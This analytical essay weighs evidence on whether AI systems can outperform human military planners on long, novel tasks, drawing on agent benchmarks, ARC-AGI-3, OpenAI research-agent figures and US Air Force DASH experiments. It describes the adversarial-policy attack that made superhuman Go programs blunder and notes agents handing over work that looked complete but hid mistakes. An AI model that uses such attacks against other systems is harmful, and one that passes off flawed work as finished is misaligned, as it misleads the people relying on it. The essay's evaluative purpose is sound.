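METR's tasks lack much of what makes military planning hard. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work. They are scored automatically and involve no other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few punish mistakes. A three-month supply effort differs from them in all four ways. Witkin also argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers. That is too strong if the question is whether agents can carry out many dependent steps, since debugging requires this.

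METR accepts much of the criticism. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons in these fields grew at similar rates but differed in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so nobody can infer the horizon for supply planning from the one for software.

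### Tests that agents still fail

*YC-Bench* focuses on delayed feedback, which METR's tasks mostly lack. An agent runs a simulated start-up for a year, over hundreds of turns. It manages employees, chooses contracts and tries to stay profitable while seeing only part of the situation. Some clients try to exploit the firm, and the payroll keeps growing, so a bad decision may harm the firm many turns later.

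Twelve models each ran the firm three times, starting with 200,000 in capital. Only three models consistently finished with more than they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finishing with an average of 1.27 million, and GLM-5 came close at 1.21 million for about an eleventh of the computing cost. Failure to spot hostile clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies. Some models also took on too much work at once.

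The simulation regularly removed older text from the model's context, so the model could keep information only by writing it in a scratchpad. Scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success. A headquarters that works in shifts has a similar problem, since the night staff knows only what the day staff wrote down. The scratchpad finding also suggests that some long-horizon failures come from poor record-keeping, which developers can improve without making the model a better strategist.

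*YC-Bench* supports the claim about long plans for most of the models it tested, but not for the best ones, which multiplied their capital about sixfold. Models stronger than Opus 4.6 have come out since. Many human founders also go bankrupt, and the reported scores compare models only with one another, so they don't show whether an experienced manager would have beaten 1.27 million.

In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues tested people as well as AI agents in three simulated environments with hidden rules to work out by experiment. A run took more than 60 tool calls (uses of an outside program or function) on average in the standard version, and over 400 in the heaviest. People scored much higher than agents built on leading models of the time, and giving the agents more room to work did not solve the problem. Luo and colleagues attribute the agents' poor results to gaps in basic abilities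 and to what they call "in-context locking", in which an agent gets stuck in a pattern from earlier in the run.

This is better evidence for premise 4 than anything in METR's data. But the agents faced unfamiliar rules as well as long runs, so the result can't show which of the two made them fail. Working out the rules early makes the remaining 300 steps easier, which gives a person who does so an advantage over an agent that guesses wrong and acts on the mistake until the end.

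In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of task length more directly, using a benchmark called HORIZON. They collected more than 3,100 runs across four kinds of work by agents based on Claude models and variants of GPT-5. The agents did well on short and medium tasks but often broke down on tasks that needed long sequences of interdependent actions.

Wang and colleagues had a language model read the records and assign a cause to each failure. Agreement between the model and human readers had a kappa of 0.84, compared with 0.61 among the human readers themselves. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. Even careful readers can therefore disagree about why a long task failed, and a headquarters reviewing a failed plan would probably have the same trouble. HORIZON compares agents at different task lengths but doesn't compare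 them with people, so it is relevant only to premise 1.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures from 2023 to 2026 and found the same broad pattern. Failures compounded nonlinearly as tasks got longer, and agents that succeeded at the parts of a task did not reliably succeed at the whole. Adding software around the model did not consistently help. The nonlinearity does not by itself show that the failure rate rises during a task, because a constant rate also produces a curve. Some of the papers reviewed predate every model in METR's table except GPT-4.

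The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one comparison METR made between AI models and people on a much longer effort. The test was based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over about two years, volunteers cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. It drew on interviews with two leading contributors and, separately, on an AI model's reading of the record. Six AI models then tried to improve an already heavily optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run.

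GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimated the budget up to which an AI model was better value than human labour, and its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. In METR's earlier tests, too, agents did small jobs faster than people but fell behind as budgets grew and tasks got harder. METR stresses that the cost of the human labour is very uncertain. Both contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, which no benchmark with a single correct answer would capture.

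### Real work inside AI companies

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on long tasks outside a benchmark. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results. The trade news site Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the range of four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene.

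OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. OpenAI cautions that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026).

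Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write software for running finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looked complete could contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct. Military staff who received a supply plan that looked complete would first have to find any such mistakes.

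OpenAI sells these agents and chose what to publish, but a company that wanted only to advertise would probably not stress that they fail at most half-day tasks. OpenAI gives no success rate for people on the same tasks. The closest comparison is a small internal poll reported by Infobae, in which 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. The poll measured preferences, not results, but it is some evidence against the idea that people remain the better partners on long work.

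Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that its agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after allowing for vague instructions and faulty tools. His figure for Google is about nine minutes. At a constant failure rate, an agent with 80% success at 16 minutes would complete about 8% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's figure for tasks of two to four hours is 46%. The most likely explanation, which Zhao also gave for METR's curves, is that the pool mixes tasks that are easy for agents with tasks that are hard for them. If so, splitting a task into shorter pieces improves reliability less than a constant failure rate would predict. An agent that can't launch a training run in three hours may also fail at the first 20 minutes of it.

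### Why the results disagree

Part of the gap between benchmark results and office work arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster, according to Naam, so a four-hour task on METR's scale could take them 24 minutes. Naam finds a 33-fold gap at 80% success, but his benchmark figure is extrapolated from a general index of AI ability. Measured against the roughly 4 hours he gives for Mythos Preview, the gap is 15-fold, and a tenfold difference in human speed would explain most of it. The 15-fold figure probably understates the gap, since OpenAI's agents in October were newer than Mythos Preview and should have done better.

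The tests also involve different kinds of task. METR's agents get a clear goal and quick feedback. *YC-Bench* adds opponents, hidden information and delay, *UltraHorizon* does not tell agents the rules, and an OpenAI researcher may not know exactly what the right result would look like. Any of these difficulties can make an agent fail even if it handles long chains of dependent steps well. The choice of models matters too, because METR's headline figure follows the best model available at the time, while the low success rate in *YC-Bench* covers twelve models of very different ability.

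Military planning is more like the messier tests. An enemy interferes, supplies run short, and the staff may wait weeks to learn whether a forecast was right. Premise 1 remains plausible for such work, but it is no longer true of long tasks in general, and the strongest models have already done well in a year-long simulation in which weaker ones failed. The messier tests also have the fewest human scores, so although they show that agents struggle, only *UltraHorizon* and a few of METR's comparisons show that people would do better.

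## What happens when the situation is new

Premise 2 of the argument is that AI systems fail in novel situations. The classic evidence, which includes serious failures, comes from agents that each learned a single game. But in September 2026 a general model learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people typically need, so whether the premise holds now depends on what kind of novelty is meant.

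### Why past cases can mislead

Training adjusts a model until its outputs fit a set of examples. Often several rules fit the examples equally well, and training cannot pick out the right one if they differ only on cases that the examples leave out. Suppose a truck burns 0.4 litres of fuel per kilometre, plus 0.02 litres for every metre it climbs, and a program learns to predict fuel use from records of convoys on flat roads. The program can ignore climbing and still predict every flat trip correctly, including trips that its developers held back to test it. For a 100-kilometre road that climbs 1,500 metres, it would then predict 40 litres per truck, but each truck would need 70.

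A supply officer who had never seen that road would still expect trucks to burn more fuel on a hill, because she knows about hills from elsewhere. A large language model has a similar advantage, since its training text covers engines and mountains. The road can therefore be fairly familiar to a general program even when it is novel to a narrow one.

Good test scores can hide a model's weakness in new situations. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests in AI reasoning, describes models that memorise features of their training examples instead of learning general causes. These models do well on test data that resembles the training data, then fail in use, often to their developers' surprise.

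Situations can be new in different ways. Sometimes a rule changes but the goal and most of the facts stay the same, as when a host government bans military convoys in daylight. Sometimes an opponent looks for the system's weaknesses. A route planner that fails in 1% of ordinary cases may then fail nearly every time, because the enemy chooses the cases. Sometimes nobody has defined the problem, so neither the staff nor the system has identified which facts matter. Before Mosul fell in 2014, for example, planners needed to ask whether all the soldiers on the Iraqi payroll existed.

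### When the rules change

OpenAI Five was a team of five agents that played Dota 2. According to Scharre, the final version won 99.4% of the more than 7,000 games it played online against 15,000 human players. But it played a reduced form of the game, with some characters and actions off limits.

In one match, OpenAI let the audience choose the agents' characters, which gave them a bad team. The agents played poorly and kept using familiar tactics that did not suit the new characters. People might have lost with that team too, so the poor result alone proves little. The agents' failure to change tactics is stronger evidence of what engineers call brittleness, where a system works well until conditions shift slightly and then fails badly.

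Game updates caused a more persistent problem. Whenever the developer of Dota 2 added characters, items or maps, OpenAI's researchers had to perform what they called "surgery" on the model to adapt it, because training from scratch would have taken too much time and money. Scharre writes that without this work, the model often struggled with even modest changes. The agents coped with new rules only because engineers who knew exactly what had changed modified them. An army that meets a new kind of jammer has to find out what has changed before anyone can repair its software.

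### When an opponent looks for the weak spot

The agent Libratus beat expert poker players, but they occasionally reached parts of the game tree (every sequence of moves the game allows) that it had not mapped, and it played badly there. Its researchers ran calculations on those parts at night, and its play there quickly improved.

The repair worked because play stopped every evening and the researchers could see which hands had gone wrong. A supply staff that replans every few days might get a similar chance to correct its software, but a unit under attack would not.

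Go programs had a flaw that was much harder to remove. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, a leading program that plays better than any person. They trained other programs, called adversarial policies, solely to beat it. These won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, not by playing Go well but by causing KataGo to make serious blunders. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

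Wang and colleagues tested versions of KataGo that had been trained against the attacker, which is the obvious defence, and found that the core weakness remained. KataGo's developers could not have inferred this weakness from the program's record against ordinary opponents, because those opponents were trying to play well and had no reason to steer the game into such strange positions.

People beat KataGo with an attack that another AI system had found, so the result is only partly a victory for human adaptability, though it is often cited as one. The attack also worked against other programs, which may be the more worrying finding for an armed force. Armies have always deceived human commanders, but an enemy with a copy of a planning tool could practise against it in private and then use the same trick on every headquarters that relied on it.

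OpenAI Five, Libratus and KataGo were narrow agents that could not read a notice that the rules had changed or use knowledge from outside their own games. Today's general models can do both, so OpenAI Five's trouble with updates is weak evidence about them. The Go result is more relevant because it concerns how to measure reliability. Even for a very strong system, an average score against ordinary opponents does not predict how it will do against an enemy who has studied it.

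### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether general models can learn rules they have never seen. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of handmade games that come without instructions or any stated rules or goals. Each game is shown on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell, and has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The model is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, so training on internet text helps a model little. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

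The designers also tried to make the games different from existing video games and from one another. They checked whether a single program could solve two games and be no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 unpublished games whose rules overlap little with those of the public games.

Unlike most of the tests described so far, this one has a human baseline. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter with it. ARC Prize's statement that humans solve 100% of the games therefore means that every game had at least two solvers, not that a typical person can solve them all. Many games had six or more solvers, but up to eight of the ten people may have failed at others.

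Wasted moves lower the score sharply. If the human baseline for a level is 10 moves and a model takes 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1%. Later levels also count for more. An agent that solved only the first level of every five-level game, in about 3.7 times as many moves as the human baseline, would score 0.5% overall. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score when the benchmark came out in March 2026, also 0.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%.

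Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models on equal terms, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories.

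Much of the shortfall in the standard harness therefore came from losing track of earlier reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that in the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the standard harness. TNW also corrected its own published comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because the scores came from different harnesses.

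OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the harness retained the model's reasoning. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support it.

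Help designed for particular games may not carry over to others. In one of ARC Prize's trials, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a game when it used a harness that researchers had built around a few of the public games. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. A headquarters that tunes an AI system on last year's exercise could likewise get excellent scores on familiar scenarios and no improvement on new ones.

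By ARC Prize's measure, Astra also learned more efficiently than people. In the Provider Adapter, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. Premise 4, that people do better than AI systems, is false of the best models for this kind of novelty.

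It remains true of many others. ARC Prize's *Results* page for November 2026 lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. But Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, scored 2.8%, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%. The page's figure for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, but the page does not list the harness used for each score, so different harnesses may explain part of the gaps. An armed force that runs a small or old model on its own secure network cannot assume that the model has the leading models' abilities.

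Some of the improvement may also have come from training that made the games less novel to the models. ARC Prize believes that developers trained their models, deliberately or not, on many tasks resembling its two earlier benchmarks. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the number code for colours from those benchmarks, although nobody had given it the code. ARC Prize does not accuse OpenAI of doing this with ARC-AGI-3, and the unpublished games were meant to make such training less useful. Still, the format was public for months before Astra's test. If developers did prepare for it, this would suggest to a military that developers can quickly make one kind of unfamiliar situation familiar to a model, provided they know in advance what kind it will be.

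ARC Prize calls Astra a major advance but does not claim it is artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games are deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same result, and their rules and goals are fixed. ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The games also let a player press a key just to find out what it does, whereas a commander who tries an unfamiliar route to see whether the enemy has mined it may lose the convoy.

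### New results in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics offer a different check on whether models can do anything new. Their solutions have not been published, so a model cannot simply reproduce them from its training data, and mathematicians can check a proof without trusting the company that announces it. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that dates from the 1970s. The conjecture is that in any network where no single link is the only connection between two parts, one can choose a set of closed loops that together use every link exactly twice.

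Other claims are vaguer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "helped solve" long-standing open problems in mathematics, which could mean anything from supplying a proof to checking a calculation. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Both companies are advertising their own products, so their claims should count only as far as outside experts confirm them.

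A single correct proof of this kind would refute the idea that models can only repeat their training data. A military planner could learn less from it about how models would perform in an unfamiliar war, because mathematicians had already stated the problem exactly, its rules could not change, and nobody was trying to make the model fail.

### Problems nobody has framed

In *AI Command and Staff* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026), Wilcox and Metcalf argue that generative AI, by its design, cannot cope with the unforeseen. They distinguish inductive reasoning, which predicts from past observations, from abductive reasoning, which they define as drawing inferences about problems never encountered before. They say commanders need abduction because decisions in war depend so heavily on context, and they cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who studied command decisions from the Korean War onwards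 and found no meaningful pattern in them. They argue that the design of generative models inhibits new recommendations in unforeseen circumstances because the models learn from existing material. They doubt that simulations would solve this, because simulations also depend largely on the data available.

Philosophers usually define abduction more loosely, as inferring the explanation that best accounts for the observations. A mechanic who hears an engine knocking and suspects a worn bearing is reasoning abductively, even if she has replaced a hundred worn bearings before. By that definition, so is a model that works out the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game from a few moves. Even if abduction has to be without precedent, the unpublished games and any confirmed new proofs are evidence that some models can do some of it.

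Wilcox and Metcalf could reply with another of their claims, that AI only combines existing concepts into new patterns, while people produce knowledge through lived experience. But if lived experience is part of the definition of knowledge, no test result could count against this claim. It would then be a claim about the nature of knowledge, and a commander could not use it to judge whether a machine's plan is likely to work.

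Freedman's finding is a problem for people too. Wilcox and Metcalf say officers often develop the skill of abduction over a whole career. If past command decisions show no pattern, it is unclear what an officer could learn from them that would help in the next war.

Wilcox and Metcalf's main example is a national security exercise on 1 July 2025. Officers training as Army strategists used Donovan, a system made by Scale AI, to help them propose a US policy in response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan. The lead facilitator said student proposals had been leaving out Taiwan and wider regional interests since Taiwan became less prominent in the news. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that raising Taiwan required abductive reasoning, which the machine lacked.

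But the students failed in the same way, so the exercise gives no sign that people do better. Wilcox and Metcalf suggest that the students relied too heavily on the machine, so its failure may have partly caused theirs. The students did depart from its advice on other points, though, and ended with a much less aggressive policy than it had first recommended. The facilitator attributed the failure to the news rather than the software.

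The example is also a poor test of reasoning without precedent. Taiwan is one of the most widely discussed issues between the United States and China, and it will have appeared many times in any large language model's training data. Wilcox and Metcalf note that neither the scenario nor the student papers mentioned it. Most likely, the model failed to recall something relevant because nothing in the prompt pointed to it. The facilitator, the only person who noticed the gap, had seen it in earlier student proposals, and so was reasoning inductively by Wilcox and Metcalf's own definitions.

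The model was probably also old. Wilcox and Metcalf name only Donovan in their account of the Taiwan exercise, but they say that Donovan ran on GPT-4o in another exercise seventeen days later. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and newer models do far better on disguised planning problems. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential" and say that the Army War College is expanding its experiments.

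More recent evidence supports a weaker version of their claim, that models are poor judges of which new ideas matter. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.2). In a biology exercise, teams found the model highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data. But Anthropic judged it "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", because it overrated minor variations on existing work and misjudged which technical details were important. A staff doing mission analysis makes the same kind of judgment when it decides which of a hundred facts about a port could ruin the plan.

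A fairer version of the Taiwan exercise would give the same scenario to a current model, to students working without AI and to students working with it. Each group would list what the scenario had left out, and judges would score the lists without knowing who produced them. Some of the missing factors should be facts that no public text connects to the crisis, because otherwise the model could do well from memory alone.

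## What the US Air Force's planning experiments found

The US Air Force has compared people with machines on the same military planning problems, which few other tests have done. In 2025 it ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the third, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the plans people wrote. This appears to contradict premise 4, that people do better than AI systems when war is long and novel. But the comparison favoured the machine in several ways, and the problems had to be solved within an hour.

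### How the experiments worked

Each DASH ran for two weeks in Las Vegas, outside the classified network. Software teams built tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions. Each experiment in 2025 covered one of them.

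DASH-1, held in April, focused on deciding which actions towards a target or a friendly unit are possible, permitted and desirable. Four companies and one military team took part, with US and Canadian battle managers. The battle managers first worked through a scenario unaided, then a similar one with the tools, according to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an article by the Air Force's public affairs staff. Decisions were seven times faster on average with the tools, and the software made errors about as often as people did. Because the unaided run came first, practice may explain some of the gain in speed, but probably not all of it.

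In DASH-2, held in July, six companies and an Air Force team wrote software to choose the best available weapon for a target. The choice often involves more than one aircraft, because a single strike may need two weapons on two aircraft, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link between them. Developers watched crews work without help, tested their tools in 45-minute simulations and revised them after hearing from the battle managers.

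The companies had two weeks to build the tools. But proposals were due on 13 June, according to GovSignals' *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model*, so the companies knew the task weeks before the event and had longer to think about it.

DASH-3, held in September, required complete courses of action. A bomber might approach a target by several routes, each with its own risks and need for tankers, jamming and cyber support. The tools had to combine routes and support within limits of fuel, time and risk. British battle managers joined the Americans and Canadians, and there were again seven development teams.

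### Four hundred times faster, but not always right

The best-known DASH-2 figures come from Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that runs the experiments. He told reporters that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) turned these figures into a ratio. The software produced 1.25 plans per second and people produced one every 320 seconds, so the software was about 400 times as fast.

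The shorter wait for a set of plans accounts for a factor of 120 in that gain, and the rest comes from the machine producing ten plans per set instead of three. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that recommendations were "sixteen-fold faster", a much lower figure, and that the number of solutions increased thirtyfold. The Air Force has not explained how the two sets of figures fit together.

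None of these speed comparisons includes the time a person needs to check the machine's work. At the rate General Claude gave, people would need about 53 minutes to write ten plans. If an officer took one minute to check each machine plan, producing and checking ten would take a little over ten minutes. The machine would then be about five times as fast as people, rather than 400 times.

Some of the plans would not have worked, so checking was necessary. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor being assigned to a target in cloudy weather. He concluded that a human would have to stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to make sure plans were viable.

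In the error General Claude described, the software failed to account for cloud, one of the most ordinary conditions in air warfare, so the error has little to do with long horizons or novelty. A separate program that checks each plan against a list of conditions could reject such a plan if the list included weather. General Claude expected developers to fix such faults, which he blamed on the two-week schedule. But he also told The War Zone that at some point a human has to decide "this is the right thing to do", which is a reason for a human role even if every fault in the software is fixed.

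His phrase "in the loop" also has more than one definition. Ohlund, in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, says that a person in the loop helps to build the decision, while a person on the loop makes a final choice after the computer has recommended, ranked and sequenced the options. The more usual definition would count both people as in the loop, because nothing happens without the second person's approval.

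Ohlund's account of DASH-2 was more favourable. He said the software's error rates were "commensurate with human error", and that fixing one algorithm would have raised one vendor's rate of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. This is compatible with what General Claude said, because people may have written unworkable plans just as often. However, the 90% figure is an estimate, and nobody reported testing the software with the algorithm fixed.

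Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At a 70% validity rate, about 90 of those 300 would be invalid. The tools ranked their options, so a battle manager would look mainly at the first few. It would be more useful to know how often those were valid, but the Air Force has not released that figure.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the purchase of the Air Force's battle management systems, favours restricted uses of AI. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he says that on narrow tasks experienced people still have a fair idea of what the answer should look like. They could be expected to notice if a plan mistakenly called for an infrared weapon under cloud, at least if they were checking three plans rather than 300.

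### Testing the 97% against the 48%

The DASH-3 figures appeared in January 2026 in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, another public affairs article. The software generated courses of action in under a minute, and 97% of those from the best tool were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met the same standard.

The first problem is that the Air Force compared the best tool with people in general. It published neither the average for all the tools nor the score of the best human crew. Choosing the best tool after seeing the scores inflates its result, because the top scorer is usually lucky as well as good. If judges marked each plan only as valid or invalid, the best tool must have written at least 29 plans, because no smaller number can produce a score that rounds to 97%. If each of the seven teams' tools wrote 29 plans,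 and each plan had a 90% chance of being valid, there would be a 79% chance that at least one tool scored 97% or higher.

This kind of luck can't explain the whole gap. A tool with a true rate of 48% would almost never score 97% on that many plans, so at least one tool probably did better than the people in the experiment. It is unknown how much better it did, or whether the typical tool also outperformed them.

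People had also done a lot of preparation for the winning tool before the clock started, which its time of under a minute leaves out. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents, ranging from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. Ohlund told Breaking Defense, in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, that the winning company had normalised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative parts into a form its software could use. In a real crisis this preparation might take longer than the 19 minutes people needed to write a plan, and somebody would have to repeat it whenever the data changed form.

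The people, by contrast, worked under conditions that Ohlund had chosen to stretch them. Most had trained in air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyber and naval forces. The tasks included protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship and investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The unclassified data differed from what the crews used at work, and the organisers kept the crews under time pressure. Many participants forgot or misremembered what they had read. The 48% is therefore a poor estimate of how an experienced staff would do on its normal work. Much of the machine's advantage seems to have been memory, so an ordinary searchable database might have closed some of the gap.

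These handicaps help excuse the crews' performance, but premise 4 is still in trouble. Its defenders say that people outperform machines precisely when conditions are unfamiliar, yet the crews did worse in conditions that were unfamiliar to them. The defenders can fairly reply that the test was not equally novel for both sides. Breaking Defense points out that the AI tools had no military education or experience either, but the winning company had fitted its tool to this task and this data, so the situation hardly differed from what the tool was built for. A fairer test of novelty would introduce something after the developers had finished, such as a jammer that appears in none of the spreadsheets.

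DASH-3 also doesn't show that developers had solved the problem General Claude described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced its effects manually, for example by declaring an airfield closed. A tool can respond correctly to a closed airfield and still send an infrared weapon into cloud. Ohlund reported that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, but that definition doesn't cover leaving out a relevant fact.

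A plan judged "viable" was not necessarily finished. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the battle managers, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. She may have used a weaker tool than the winner, or the judges may have passed plans that still needed work. Either is possible, because the published scoring standard consists only of the words "viable" and "valid".

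The Air Force's public accounts leave out most of what an outsider would need to check the result. They do not include the number of plans or crews, the scoring rules, who the judges were, or whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. They also do not identify the companies or the type of AI behind each tool, so it is unclear whether the result applies to large language models. The Air Force was reporting on its own programme through its public affairs office, and it wants to buy software of this kind. According to Air Force Research Laboratory documents, the model behind the experiments supplies measures of performance and a basis for experimental design, so a fuller record may well exist.

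Older work set a somewhat better example by giving enough detail for readers to see its limits. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes an Army experiment at Fort Leavenworth in which one team of eight majors and lieutenant colonels planned by hand while a second team of eight used decision aids. Two teams are too few to separate the effect of the software from the officers' abilities.

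The figures have spread despite the missing details. In 2026 an essay in War on the Rocks used them to argue for smaller headquarters staffs, though it noted that the data was prepared and the trial was brief. Ohlund was more cautious, telling Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use or could replace human planners.

The result counts against premise 4 as a general rule. The work was military, complicated and unfamiliar to the people doing it, but that was not enough to give them an advantage. On short problems with the relevant facts written down in advance, a well-prepared tool can probably match or beat a crew working under pressure.

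### Why an hour's planning reveals little about a campaign

The DASH tasks were long only in the sense that a strike plan has steps that depend on one another. A bomber that arrives before its jamming support may not survive, for example, so a tool that handles such plans well has some ability to manage dependent steps. But the crews had an hour, and did not have to keep a plan sensible for weeks. The published scores rate the plans as written, not how they fared once an enemy reacted. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about how well AI systems plan over long periods or respond to late feedback.

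Writing courses of action is one of 13 steps the Air Force counts in producing an executable plan. If software did each step with 97% reliability, errors were independent and nobody corrected them, about 67% of plans would be sound. At 70% reliability per step, about 1% would be. A high score on one step is therefore weak evidence about the whole process, regardless of how far ahead the plan reaches.

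In May 2026 the Air Force began linking the three functions from the 2025 experiments in its Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint, or MASH, so that one company's tool could pass its output to another's. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six with the tool, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). He was comparing the team with its own performance a week earlier, so practice may again have helped. Ohlund said that decisions came much faster but that analysis was continuing. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the plans improved in the second week, but does not give the rate of viable plans, which would have shown whether errors accumulated from one tool to the next.

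Another DASH followed in July 2026, and its announced subject was closer to long-range planning. A notice carried by G2Xchange called for tools to "posture and sustain" forces, which meant finding gaps, weighing trade-offs and assessing enemy counter-moves. The final task may have been narrower, since a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) describes tools that recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action.

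The scenarios included logistics and changes to the rules of engagement during play, which would make them a better test of novelty than DASH-3. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund says the experiments are "moving beyond simple, reactive scenarios" towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. The laboratory's software measured each trial as it ran, with and without the companies' tools, but the article gives no figures for speed or viability.

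## What models do with staff analysis and crisis decisions

The software and crews in the Air Force's DASH experiments worked on problems that others had defined. In mission analysis, a staff has to define the problem itself, which is closer to the novel situations in premise 2. It also has to look ahead to identify the decisions the commander will face and the information each will need. On MA-Bench, a 2026 test of mission analysis, the best AI model got 62% of the items right, and models did worst on the parts that require looking ahead. But the test has no human scores. The other main evidence comes from simulated crises, which show how models behave under pressure but seldom whether people would do better.

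### How MA-Bench works

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues built ten fictional crises set in real countries. For each one they assembled ten to twelve documents of the kind a staff receives, such as an intelligence summary, legal annexes and the commander's initial guidance. They deliberately left gaps in the documents, and some of the figures conflict. Each of twenty models got all the documents for a crisis in one prompt and had to write a mission analysis brief of no more than 3,000 words. Every model wrote at least three briefs per crisis.

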